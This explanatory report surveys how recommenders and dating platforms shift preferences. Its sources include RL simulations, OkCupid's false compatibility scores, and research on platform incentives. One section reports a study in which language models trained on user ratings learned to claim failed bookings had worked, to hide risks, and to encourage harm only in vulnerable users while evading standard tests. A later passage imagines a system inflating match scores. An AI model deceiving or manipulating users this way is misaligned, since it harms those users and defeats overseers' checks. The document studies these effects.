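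When the feed was random, most users drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning, a method that learns by trial and error to maximise total reward, moved them in the opposite direction and concentrated them in one region of the circle. Its discount factor was 0.99, and a myopic version with a factor of 0 moved users the same way, though less strongly. The myopic version had no incentive to shape future tastes, but the items it chose to engage users immediately still changed what they liked.

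*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes another simulation with a similar result, by Evans and Kasirzadeh. Their simulated users became more extreme after seeing opposing political views, and a simple recommender learned to exploit this, polarising them.

### Measuring the shift and penalising it

To judge whether a recommender has moved people too far, Carroll and colleagues compare users' tastes with "safe shifts", meaning changes that they trust not to be especially harmful. Let *x*ₜ be the item a user chooses at step *t*, *u*ₜ their taste at that point, and *s*ₜ the taste they would have had under a safe shift. The distance is

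*D* = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *s*ₜ]

where each product is the engagement the item would bring under that taste, and E is the average over the possible choices. In the three-round example, a user whose taste shifts receives items worth 4, 8 and 8 by their taste at the time. By their original taste the same items are worth 4 each, so the distance is 8.

Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts. One is no change at all, which is crude because people's tastes change anyway. The other is the "natural" shift, which serves as the baseline. Ideally, this would be how someone's tastes would develop if they could see and absorb all the content. Nobody can observe that, so Carroll and colleagues use the tastes people develop with a random feed. *Constructive Alignment* also compares preferences with a baseline, but the choice of baseline depends partly on cultural and developmental context.

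The penalised recommender gets a reward for engagement minus a share of both distances. With the weights in the experiment, this is the same as adding up the engagement its choices would bring under three sets of tastes: the user's tastes at the time, their original tastes and their natural ones. The results, with full knowledge of how the simulated users work, were as follows:

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Natural tastes | Sum |
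|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement, but its recommendations had a slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. On the combined score, it did 35% worse than the myopic system, which did 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon system.

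The penalised system was bound to have an advantage in these percentages because it was trained to maximise the combined score. The equal weights in that score are also a choice, and ranking the three systems by engagement alone reverses their order. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement from the penalty slight, but 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49, and also below the ordinary myopic system's result. That loss would matter to a company paid by engagement.

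A penalty of this kind also discourages shifts without ruling them out. In the earlier example, suppose the user's original and natural tastes both value the familiar type at 5 and the new one at 4. With equal weights, the familiar type scores 15 per round. The new type scores 12 at first, and 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 once the user's taste has shifted. An attempt therefore lowers the score by 3 in the round when it is made and raises it by 0.3 on average in each later round. It no longer increases the expected total over three rounds, but it still does over twelve.

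### Estimating tastes from choices

A real company cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them, using 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The model estimates a user's next taste from what they have seen and chosen so far. A formula for how tastes lead to choices turns this estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices in the data.

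To test a new recommender before launch, the company would run the recommender's feed through the model, sample a likely choice, add both to the history and repeat. The model inferred tastes almost as well as a method that was given the true rule for how tastes change. It still did reasonably well when the formula linking tastes to choices was somewhat wrong.

The learned model was less reliable on the system that most needed checking, an unpenalised long-horizon recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained against it. The model gave this recommender a combined score of 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. Most of the error came from the natural baseline, by which the model estimated the recommendations to be worth 1.48 instead of −1.83. The estimate for the penalised system was close to the truth (15.15 against 15.52), so the ranking was right. But anyone relying on the model's estimate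 would have thought the worst system about twice as good as it was.

With real users, researchers would have no true score to check against. Different tastes can produce the same choices, so the inference depends on the formula assumed to link tastes to choices. If the formula leaves out the effect of a false compatibility score, for instance, the model could mistake a changed belief for a changed taste. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably depend on many beliefs that their simulated users don't have. They also acknowledge that they designed the setting so that a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive. The experiment shows that such a learner can find and use a way to change tastes when one exists, but not how often one exists.

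### Drift on both sides without a motive

Only the users' tastes move in that simulation. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, let both sides of a content platform change. Each user has a taste *u* and each creator a style *v*, both of them arrows of length 1 in a space with any number of dimensions. The recommender usually favours creators whose style fits the user. After each round, a user who has seen creator *v* updates to

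*u* ← norm[*u* + ηᵤ *f*(*v*, *u*) *v*]

and a creator whom the system has shown to a set *J* of users updates to

*v* ← norm[*v* + (η꜀ / |*J*|) Σ *g*(*u*ⱼ, *v*) *u*ⱼ]

where the sum runs over the users in *J*, and "norm" rescales the arrow to length 1. The rates ηᵤ and η꜀ set how fast each side changes. The functions *f* and *g* are positive when the user likes the content and negative when they don't, so users move towards what they like and away from what they dislike, and creators do the same with their audiences.

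A user and a creator whose arrows are about 37° apart have a fit of 0.80. With both rates at 0.1, *f* equal to the fit and *g* equal to 1, a single recommendation brings them to about 31° apart and raises the fit to 0.86. If the user disliked the creator, the recommendation would move them further apart.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, almost every such system ends up with all users and creators in a single cluster or in two opposite ones. The conditions are:

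- Every creator has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching every user in every round.
- Creators respond only to whether a user likes or dislikes them, not to how much.
- Any liked or disliked item has at least a minimum effect *L* on the user, and *f* never exceeds 1 in size.
- Users' rate of change ηᵤ is below ½, and creators' rate η꜀ is at most ηᵤ*L*/2.

The proof uses the fact that a polarised system stays polarised. From almost any starting point, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to such a state. Every recommendation has a positive probability, so the sequence does too, and it is certain to occur over enough attempts. The theorem doesn't give a time frame. In simulations with 100 users and 50 creators, polarisation usually appeared within 1,000 rounds, even though the settings violated some of the theorem's conditions.

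Showing each user only the *k* creators who fit them best can prevent this outcome, because it breaks the first condition. Suppose 50 creators form five separate clusters of ten, and each user sees only the ten closest creators. All ten belong to the user's own cluster, so nothing pulls users towards another cluster, and the clusters can last forever. Lin and colleagues prove that such lasting arrangements exist, not that a system will reach one, but the limit did reduce polarisation in their simulations. On a measure where 1 means complete polarisation, the average was 1.00 with no limit, 0.50 when users saw only their top ten creators and 0.27 when they saw only one. However, the limit leaves each user with almost no variety. Hiding only the creators a user would dislike also allows several clusters to last in theory, but it still led to severe polarisation in the simulations.

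The recommender in this system applies a fixed rule and does not learn to plan ahead. No part of the system benefits from the drift. So if both sides of a platform have moved closer together, that is not evidence that its algorithm learned to move them. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result when only the users change. If users come to like what they already lean towards a little more each time they see it, their estimated preferences keep strengthening and never settle.

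Lin and colleagues also find that when creators respond to their audiences, uniform recommendations polarise the system fastest, because every creator adapts to much the same mixture of users. This is a problem for using a random feed as a baseline, as Carroll and colleagues do when they treat it as the nearest thing to no influence. A matchmaker that gave everyone random introductions would still influence both sides, so the results would not show what people would have wanted if left alone.

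Content creators are only roughly comparable to workers or daters. A video can reach a million people at once, but a person can only go on so many dates. Creators in the model also never turn a viewer down, so a match doesn't require both sides to agree. And creators change what they offer, which isn't the same as changing what they want. A worker who learns a new skill because employers keep asking for it has changed in the way a creator does, while one who comes to enjoy a kind of work they used to avoid has changed their tastes.

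### Language models that learn whom to deceive

A matchmaker could also influence people through conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained fairly small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn good ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made responses that got a thumbs up more likely and those that got a thumbs down less likely.

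In one task the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic.

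In the third task, a set of therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when a user wanted encouragement. It learned this even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, and it treated the rest normally. It could distinguish the two groups by background details, such as signs that a user was gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot.

The remedies helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety data made little difference in the therapy task, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not change, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they were the same as before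 training.

These conversations lasted one or two turns, so the manipulation did not need a long horizon. In the earlier arithmetic, a myopic learner would avoid shifting tastes because the shift lowered reward at first and raised it only later, whereas a lie about a booking is rewarded at once. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They expect better training methods to make long-horizon manipulation more effective.

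The models mostly learned to change users' beliefs and choices. A user who wrongly thinks they have a ticket has a false belief, and someone who tries smoking after hearing only the benefits has made a badly informed choice. The users in the therapy task already wanted what the model encouraged. Nobody measured whether users' tastes changed and stayed changed, and such a change would mean little in simulated users.

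Even so, the targeting matters for two-sided markets. Suppose 2% of people on each side of a dating app were easy to influence. If men and women were paired at random, both people would be easy to influence in only one pair in 2,500. But with 10,000 people on each side, there would be 200 such men and 200 such women, who could form 40,000 different pairs, and a matchmaker decides who meets whom. The rarity of vulnerable people would therefore offer less protection on a dating app than with a chatbot that can't choose its users.

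### Tests with real users and mutual consent

Experiments on working platforms have so far measured behaviour. Kalimeris and colleagues tested one of their remedies on a large video recommender at Facebook, reducing some users' exposure to potentially objectionable videos. Engagement rose by up to 2%, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's taste had changed. If their model of growing preferences is right, amplifying a taste lowered engagement in this case, so maximising engagement would have favoured avoiding it.

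*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a live video recommender trained by reinforcement learning. One correction to its training method nearly tripled how often it proposed videos from outside the usual top ranks, and another raised watch time by 0.85%. Such a method is used because today's recommendation affects what the user will want tomorrow. According to the survey, however, the experiment did not establish that the gains came from accounting for this effect.

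Neither case required consent from the recommended item. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) tested a system that needs consent from both sides. On Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job platform, recruiters see a list of candidates and message some of them, and the candidates decide whether to reply. The usual ranking, like CoupLink's, multiplies the chance that a recruiter will message a candidate by the chance that the candidate will reply. This favours candidates who are already popular, while those who hear from few recruiters are more likely to leave. The new version raised the scores of candidates who had received fewer than three recent messages, provided they had a reasonable chance of a match.

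For four weeks in late 2025, about 3,000 recruiters used each version. The odds that a candidate would stop using the site were about 4% lower with the new ranking (odds ratio 0.957), but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.128). Many candidates also appeared in both groups' lists, which makes the comparison less clear. The number of matches was 5.4% higher, also not a statistically significant difference, and there was no sign that more companies left. The designers themselves set the rule for boosting candidates, and Ute and colleagues neither modelled nor measured tastes. Even a clearer result would have shown only that candidates stay when more recruiters contact them, which can happen without any change in what they want.

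*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender that estimates how likely each user on both sides of a dating platform is to stay after a given number of matches. The first few matches usually matter most. The system then ranks candidates by how much a match would raise the combined chance that both people stay. In tests with simulated users and data from a Japanese dating platform, this kept more users than maximising matches or equalising exposure did.

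Like CoupLink's system, this one takes the probability that two people will like each other as given. Its objective would reward raising that probability and persuading people to be content with fewer matches. A version that could learn how its recommendations alter the curves or the probabilities would face the same kind of choice as the recommender with the familiar and the new option, except that it could influence two people's preferences instead of one's.

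## OkCupid's experiment with false compatibility scores

In July 2014, the dating site OkCupid, which had about four million visitors a month, disclosed that it had shown some users false compatibility scores. Christian Rudder, a co-founder and the site's president, described the test in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014), a post on the company's blog. The false scores appear to have changed how people on both sides of a pair behaved. Rudder concluded that the scores made people like each other, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

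### What the score meant and how OkCupid falsified it

OkCupid's users answer questions, say how they would like a partner to answer, and mark how much each question matters. As Malysz (2016), in *OKCupid*, explains, a question is worth between 0 points ("irrelevant") and 250 ("mandatory"). A user's satisfaction with someone is the share of the available points that the other person's answers earn. The match percentage is

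√(A's satisfaction with B × B's satisfaction with A)

with a deduction if the two have answered few of the same questions. If Aya would be 90% satisfied with a man and he would be 40% satisfied with her, the score is 60%. A score of 90% means that neither figure can be below 81%, so it tells each person both that the other would suit them and that the other is likely to be interested.

OkCupid first took pairs with a true score of 30% and told some of them that it was 90%. According to Malysz, the chance that one would send the other a message rose from 14.2% to 16.9%. OkCupid then widened the test. As Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users* reports, the company took pairs with true scores of 30%, 60% and 90% and showed each pair one of those three numbers at random. Success meant that a first message led to an exchange of at least four, the company's internal threshold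 for a real conversation. The success rates for the lowest and highest scores were:

| True score | Told 30% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Showing people a 90% match score instead of 30% added 7 percentage points for poor matches and 4 for good ones. Being a good match rather than a poor one added 6 points when the site displayed 30% and 3 when it displayed 90%. These figures fit Rudder's statement to NPR that the company's estimate of compatibility was about half the story and the label was the other half.

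The table covers only pairs in which somebody wrote first, and people who write to a supposed 30% match may differ from those who write to a supposed 90% match. Multiplying the chance of a first message by the chance that it led to a conversation avoids this problem. For pairs with a true score of 30%, the chance of a conversation was about 1.4% with the true score (0.142 × 0.10) and 2.9% with the false one (0.169 × 0.17). If both rates describe the same pairs, the false score doubled the number of conversations, mostly because more first messages led to one.

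### How much the numbers can support

Rudder's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. He mentioned "five-hundred or so people who sent messages" in an interview for WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match*, but told NPR that the test involved "a thousand users or whatever it was".

Suppose 500 people sent one message each, spread evenly over the nine combinations of true and displayed scores. Each combination would then have about 55 messages. The difference between 10% and 17% would have a standard error, or typical random error, of about 6.5 points, so chance could easily explain it. For that difference to be twice its standard error, each combination would need about 190 messages, or 1,700 in total. The difference between 16% and 20% would need about 740 per combination. Some users may have sent several messages, which would make the results more reliable. But Rudder's claim that the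 "mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth" rests on comparing 17% with 16%, and a sample of this size can't show that two rates are equal.

### Did suggestion make people like each other?

Even if the effect is real, people could have behaved this way because they trusted the score. Rudder says the true match percentage predicts whether messages succeed, how long conversations last and whether people exchange contact details. A user who has found the score reliable has good reason to take a high one seriously.

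In Aya's case, a high score raised her estimate of the chance that a man over 40 would suit her from 0.1 to 0.4, which was enough to make her reply. A reliable score can justify that jump, because evidence changes an estimate by the rule

new odds = old odds × (how often suitable men get this score ÷ how often unsuitable men get it)

Before she sees a score, the odds that a man would suit her are 1 to 9. If a score of 90% is six times as common among men who would suit her as among men who wouldn't, seeing that score raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 0.4.

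The same reasoning can explain why conversations continued. Suppose his first message is dull, and dull messages are twice as common from unsuitable men. Her odds that he is suitable fall to 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25, and continuing is still worth 1. Without the high score, the same message would have lowered the probability to about 0.05, and she would have stopped. A commenter on Rudder's post described doing something similar on dates, sitting through two hours with boring matches above 90% in the hope that things would improve.

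The sociologist Lisa Wade found it interesting that the false score worked at all, since users could also see photos, profiles and answers to questions, and should have been able to spot a poor match. But they may not have looked closely. In another test, OkCupid hid the profile text half the time, and Rudder estimated that the text accounted for less than 10% of how people rated a profile. One of Wade's readers added that the score had usually been right before, so someone who seemed like a 60% match but was rated 80% deserved the benefit of the doubt.

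None of this rules out Rudder's explanation. A 90% score also implies that the other person is likely to be interested, and the experiments Antler cites suggest that people like someone more when they think that person likes them. A false belief could therefore lead to real liking. OkCupid could have tested this by correcting the score and seeing who kept talking. It did tell users the true score afterwards, but the post doesn't report what they did next. The company also didn't measure whether any of these pairs met, enjoyed meeting or formed a relationship.

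### The day without photos

Another episode in the same post gives a hint of how long such effects last. On 15 January 2013, OkCupid removed every photo from the site for seven hours to promote a blind-date app. Fewer people used the site, but compared with a normal Tuesday, users answered first messages 44% more often and exchanged contact details sooner, according to Live Science. When the photos returned at 4 p.m., 2,200 people were in conversations that had started without photos, and Rudder writes that those conversations "melted away".

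Hiding the photos had changed whom people talked to, but apparently not what they looked for. The comparison with the false scores is loose, because restoring the photos added information instead of correcting a lie. The people who stayed on a dating site without photos were also unusual, and many online conversations end anyway.

Data from the blind-date app support the same conclusion. Women enjoyed their dates about equally regardless of the man's looks, and men's experience was very similar. Yet the same women judged looks as harshly as everyone else when choosing online, so their online choices were a poor guide to whom they would enjoy meeting.

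### Would the users have objected?

The false scores served the matchmaker's objective, which is one of the two marks of manipulation. In the radio interview *It's Not OK Cupid* (Zwillich and Rudder, 2014), Rudder agreed that the company had run the test for its own benefit and not for the public good. He argued that users benefited too, because without such tests the site might give all its visitors recommendations that were worse than random.

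It is harder to judge whether users would have rejected the scores had they understood them. According to Illinois Humanities' *In The News* (2015), Rudder said at a public event that none of the users in the intentionally bad matches had complained. But he told Zwillich that the company had notified every user who sent a message under a false score. Someone who saw a false 30% and passed over a good match would have sent nothing, and might never have learned of the test. Other users objected publicly. One commenter on the blog, who had turned men down because of the percentages, felt betrayed.

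### Telling people who might like them

A platform can also change whom people approach by giving them accurate information about the other side. Shi and Zhang (2019), in *Your Preference or Mine?*, tested this on a large American dating site that had not previously offered recommendations. They randomly assigned 5,559 men and 5,196 women to four groups, each of which received a daily list of 100 people:

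- "People you might prefer" drew on the profiles of those the user had visited or contacted.
- "People who might prefer you" drew on those who had visited or contacted the user.
- The mutual list drew on people with whom the user had exchanged visits and messages, and its title said that the preference might run both ways.
- The control group saw popular users in random order, under the title "System Recommendation".

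Over the following week, users of all three personalised lists sent more messages to recommended people than the control group did, though two of the three increases among men were statistically weak. The three lists did not clearly differ in the number of messages sent, but they did differ in how popular the recipients were. Users shown people they might prefer tended to choose the more popular ones, while users of the other two lists chose people slightly less popular than those they passed over. These differences were small. The candidates men saw had an average popularity score of about 8.6. Men's choices scored about 0.08 above the rest of the list when it showed people they might prefer, and about 0.03 below it when it showed people who might prefer them.

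The lists that accounted for the other side's preferences also produced more replies and more matches. Shi and Zhang define a match as three rounds of back-and-forth messages. For the same number of messages sent, "People who might prefer you" raised matches by 0.019 for men and 0.014 for women on the study's logarithmic scale. The increases from "People you might prefer" were 0.008 for men and 0.006 for women, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

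The experiment changed both the people on the list and the title above it, so it cannot isolate the title's effect. If the new lists had changed what users found attractive, their choices in the site's ordinary search tool should have changed too. But Shi and Zhang found no significant difference between the groups in how many people users contacted through search or how popular those people were. This suggests that users responded to better odds of a reply, or to the different people listed, while their tastes stayed much the same, at least for a week.

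Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets*, studied a dating platform where users normally incur a cost to find out whether someone likes them. When some users received this information free, they matched with people less similar to themselves. An observer who saw only the matches might conclude that those users had come to prefer different kinds of partners.

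### Compatibility badges and familiar faces

OkCupid's users had long experience with its scores, but Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, tested a made-up algorithm that was new to participants. To make it credible, they gave participants a fake personality test and then all the same vague report. Participants rated the algorithm's accuracy at 6.7 out of 9 on average.

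In the first dating experiment, 280 people looked at 40 photos for one second each, then rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to message each of eight potential dates. For one group, four of the eight carried a "+90% compatibility" badge. A second group saw no badges, but four of the eight faces had each appeared five times among the earlier photos. A third group received neither treatment. Agudo and Matute varied which faces they promoted, so the results do not depend on some faces being more attractive.

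Familiar faces got higher ratings than new ones (*p* = 0.003), but the badge had no statistically significant effect (*p* = 0.083). A second experiment, with 198 people in its dating groups, gave similar results. Agudo and Matute conclude that people choosing dates are influenced more by covert methods than by explicit recommendations.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. In the first experiment, the badge and the repeated photos had the same average effect, 0.24 standard deviations. The reported *p* values also appear to include a strict correction for multiple comparisons, since the badge's test statistic would give about 0.008 without one. In the second experiment, the badge's effect was 0.21 and familiarity's was 0.41. The badge probably had a small effect, which is consistent with OkCupid's modest increase in first messages.

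The familiarity result comes closer to a change in taste. Seeing a face five times reveals nothing about whether that person would be a good partner, although some participants may have taken the repetition as a recommendation. A dating app decides how often each face appears, so it could use this effect without telling users anything false. But participants rated strangers from photos minutes after seeing them, and nobody tested whether the preference lasted or would remain after a conversation.

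### What a learning system would do with the score

People at OkCupid falsified the scores to test their algorithm. But a system rewarded for conversations and free to set the displayed score could discover by trial and error that inflated scores lead to more conversations. If the published rates are accurate, it would learn to show 90% to both the worst and the best matches. If both groups sent equal numbers of messages, 15% of the messages would lead to conversations with honest scores, and 18.5% would if everyone were shown 90%.

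The system would not need to plan far ahead, because the reward comes soon after the lie, as with the chatbot that lied about bookings. It also would not have to persuade each side separately, since both people see the same score. Whether a company would want this depends partly on how it earns money.

However, a score of 90% for everyone would soon stop meaning anything, and users who noticed would ignore it. A long-horizon learner could do better by giving false scores less often. Suppose that 10 of 100 men would suit Aya and the app can identify them. If it gives a high score only to those 10, she replies to all of them and gains 10 from each, or 100 in total. If it also gives a high score to 50 of the 90 unsuitable men, a man with a high score still has a 1 in 6 chance of suiting her, compared with 1 in 10 among all the men. A reply is then worth zero to her on average, because the gain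 of 100 from the suitable men equals the loss from 50 wasted evenings at 2 each. With slightly fewer than 50 false scores, replying is just worthwhile, even if she knows how often the scores are false. The app gets almost six times as many replies, and she loses nearly all the benefit of using it, without any change in her tastes.

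## Dating apps that earn from search and use AI to choose partners

Dating apps earn most of their money from people who are still looking for someone. They sell subscriptions and extra features, most of which cost between $15 and $50 according to Marketplace, and some also sell advertising. When a match lasts, the company loses two customers, but couples recommend the app to their friends and its reputation improves.

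Cui and Hamilton point out in *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* that a subscription platform that could identify a user's perfect match would have a financial incentive never to reveal it. This incentive exists only if the match would attract too few new users to make up for the lost subscriptions, and if no rival is likely to reveal it instead. Suppose two people each pay $20 a month and would have stayed for another six months. If they leave together, the company loses $240. If a typical new user pays $200 before leaving, the match has to attract an average of at least 1.2 new users to make up the loss.

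### When competition repairs the incentive

*Matchmaker competition and technology provision* (Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan, 2018) models companies that choose how well their technology matches people. A monopolist that can charge high fees loses more when a customer leaves after finding a match, so its incentive to improve the technology is weakest when users value the service most. Intense competition reverses this because it keeps profit margins low and better matching wins customers from rivals.

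Competition works less well when users care about how many other people are on the app, or when they are patient. In the first case, everyone who leaves with a partner makes the app less attractive to those who remain, which gives the company a reason to match people less precisely. In the second, as Wu and Padmanabhan explain in INSEAD Knowledge's *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, people in no hurry to settle down will stay with a cheaper, less effective service until they feel ready, so even competing companies have less reason to improve.

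Wu and colleagues treat patience as fixed, but it is a taste an app might influence. If an app made casual dating more appealing, its users might stay longer and demand less of its technology. Whether the company would profit is unclear, because patient users also pay less.

Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, shows how a monopolist could use data about its users to prolong their search. A simplified example shows how this works. A user pays 2 a month and receives one introduction each month. A good match is worth 10 to the user and a poor one is worth 2. If each introduction is good with probability *q*, a user who holds out for a good match expects to search for 1/*q* months and pay 2/*q*. Holding out is worthwhile as long as

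10 − 2/*q* ≥ 2

which means *q* must be at least 0.25. An app that could make a good introduction every time would collect only 2. By making one only a quarter of the time, it keeps the user for four months on average and collects 8. The poor matches may be happy to accept this user, but they get rejected and have to keep paying too.

If the app could charge 8 for an immediate good match, it would earn the same amount sooner and the user would be no worse off. Gieselmann suggests several reasons why companies don't do this. Companies may be unable to charge such high fees, users may prefer advertisements to paying, and users who overestimate their desirability expect a short search and so underestimate what monthly fees will cost them.

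By contrast, the company in *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (2025) has no incentive to keep users unmatched for longer, even though it collects fees only from unmatched users, and every meeting on its platform leads to a match. Pricing seems to explain the difference. That company can offer different contracts to different types of user, while Gieselmann's company delays matches when it cannot charge each type enough.

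*Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models a monopolist platform whose users may break up with their partners and return. In the model, the platform profits from helping people meet faster, because faster meetings make returning more attractive. But it loses profit if it gives them better information about how well they fit, because couples who fit well stay together. Users would benefit from both changes.

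These are theoretical results about incentives, and none shows that a dating company withholds good matches. The closest to direct evidence is an anecdote from the recruiting industry. A senior executive told Wu and colleagues that his or her firm's technology was satisfying clients faster than the sales team could replace them, and that the firm had experimented with a less effective version. Wu and Padmanabhan say they are not accusing matchmaking firms of deliberately providing poor technology, since a firm that couldn't satisfy customers would not survive for long. They suggest charging a commission for success or, where that is impractical, a larger upfront fee for a longer period.

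### The lawsuit against Match Group

On 14 February 2024, users sued Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, in a federal court in California. Their central claim was that the company designs its apps to keep people using them instead of helping them find relationships (Ortutay, 2024, *Dateless?*). The complaint alleged that "addictive, game-like design features" lock users into a "perpetual pay-to-play loop" (quoted in MLex, *Litigation alleging dating apps have addictive design (US)*).

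Match Group called the claims "preposterous", according to Top Class Actions, and replied that countless people had deleted its apps after using them to begin relationships. That is probably true, but an app could produce many couples and still produce fewer than it would if it earned nothing from continued search.

The court never decided whether the allegations were true. In late 2024 it ruled that the users had to bring their claims individually through arbitration (Clarkson Law Firm, *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration*, 2024). The case has since ended, according to MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (3 December 2025).

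Match Group agreed in August 2025 to pay $14 million to the Federal Trade Commission (Morris, 2025, *Match Group agrees to pay $14 million to the FTC*). The settlement concerned deceptive advertising and other business practices, including the promotion of a "six-month guarantee". It did not cover how the apps choose matches.

Even if the apps had been found to be addictive, that would not have shown that they changed what users wanted in a partner, because someone can form a strong habit of swiping and still look for the same kind of person.

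### How expectations make people more or less selective

An app can also change whom people accept by changing whom they expect to meet next. In the example where Aya decided whether to reply to a man over 40, moving on to the next profile had a value of zero. In practice, that value depends on whom she would meet next and how soon, and the app controls both.

*Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2021) models how people search for partners on an app. When two people meet, they learn how much a match would be worth, and this value is the same for both. Each then accepts the match or waits for someone else, at the risk that a life event will make them leave the app unmatched. The best strategy is to accept any match worth more than a set threshold.

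Suppose match values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that after each refusal Aya has a 90% chance of still being on the app for the next introduction. Her threshold *T* equals the value of waiting:

*T* = 0.9 × E[max(*v*, *T*)]

where *v* is the value of the next match and E is the average. The solution is about 6.3. If the men face the same prospects, they set the same threshold.

If the app introduces only pairs whose match values lie between 0 and 6, the threshold falls to about 3.8. If it instead keeps the original range but makes introductions so slowly that each person has only a 50% chance of still being there for the next one, the threshold falls to about 2.7. In either case, two people would accept a match worth 4 that both would have refused before. Their tastes have not changed, because the match is still worth 4 to each of them.

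An app that profits from longer searches could instead raise the threshold. If Aya wrongly believed that match values ran as high as 15, she would accept only matches worth at least 9.4 and refuse 94% of the men she met instead of 63%.

Yu (2018), in *Search, Selectivity, and Market Thickness in Two-Sided Markets*, tested the effect of such beliefs on a large dating app in two neighbouring countries. The experiment changed what users believed about the number of potential partners and the number of rivals, without changing the actual numbers:

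| What users believed | Likes for less desirable users | Likes for more desirable users |
|---|---|---|
| 50% more potential partners | 3% less likely | 2.8% more likely |
| 50% more rivals | 2.3% more likely | 4.5% less likely |

The effects are small, but they support the theory. People who thought they had more options became choosier and got fewer matches, while those who thought they had more competition became less choosy and got more. From these results, Yu estimates that if a small market actually had 25% more men and women, men would get 12% fewer matches and women 18% fewer, because men would like fewer women. Men would become much less likely to like less desirable women, and women would respond by becoming more likely to like less desirable men.

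Platforms can sometimes help users by influencing how selective they are. Immorlica and colleagues look for the introductions that would maximise users' total welfare. Their method restricts choice heavily by dividing the market into separate groups, each with only one type of person on one side. It still guarantees at least a quarter of the welfare that would be possible if everyone accepted the partner the platform chose. Some users may pay for less choice. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yildirim, 2018) shows that people with poor outside alternatives can prefer a platform that limits everyone's options, because they then face less competition.

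### What CoupLink's system has reason to encourage

The CoupLink study shows how much depends on what a matchmaker tries to maximise. Sekiya and colleagues used the company's predictions to build rankings for both sides and fed them into a version of deferred acceptance. Strategy-proofness was irrelevant because users didn't submit rankings. The procedure only decided which women to show to which men, given a limit on how many lists each woman could appear on.

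If the system ranks every pair by its probability of a match, the man and woman in each pair rank each other by the same number. Sekiya and colleagues prove that deferred acceptance then reduces to a much simpler procedure. The system goes through all pairs from the most to the least likely match, and recommends the woman to the man unless his list is full or she has reached her limit. This makes the method fast enough for a large app.

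In a simulated market of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each man saw 25 women. Showing each woman to at most 25 men reduced matches from 0.35 to 0.30 per man per day and did not increase effective dates, a measure that gives less weight to matches with women who have many other matches. With a looser limit of 40 men, matches fell only to 0.34 and effective dates rose by about 5%.

However, a woman doesn't see how many men the app has shown her to. She sees likes and matches, so Sekiya and colleagues also tried capping the expected number of these. They tested the caps in a simulation of about 8,000 men and 5,000 women, using CoupLink's predictions for April 2025:

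| Ranking and daily cap for each woman | Likes per woman | Matches per man | Effective dates per man | Woman's chance of any match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted likes, no cap | 5.38 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 3.4% |
| Predicted matches, no cap | 3.69 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 8.6% |
| Predicted matches, 140 men | 3.61 | 0.103 | 0.061 | 9.0% |
| Predicted matches, 22 expected likes | 3.31 | 0.105 | 0.060 | 9.1% |
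| Predicted matches, 1.5 expected matches | 3.66 | 0.093 | 0.062 | 9.3% |

Ranking by predicted matches instead of likes tripled the number of matches, even though men sent about a third fewer likes. Capping expected matches then raised effective dates by about 8% and gave more women at least one match. But the cap also cut total matches by a quarter and lowered a man's chance of getting any match from 5.1% to 4.0%.

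CoupLink tried the cap of 1.5 expected matches in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, from 13 to 26 January 2026. Sekiya and colleagues compared the change there with the change in Kansai and Tokai, which kept the old system. Women in Kanto received about 0.26 more likes a day than they otherwise would have, but matches showed no clear change and messages fell slightly.

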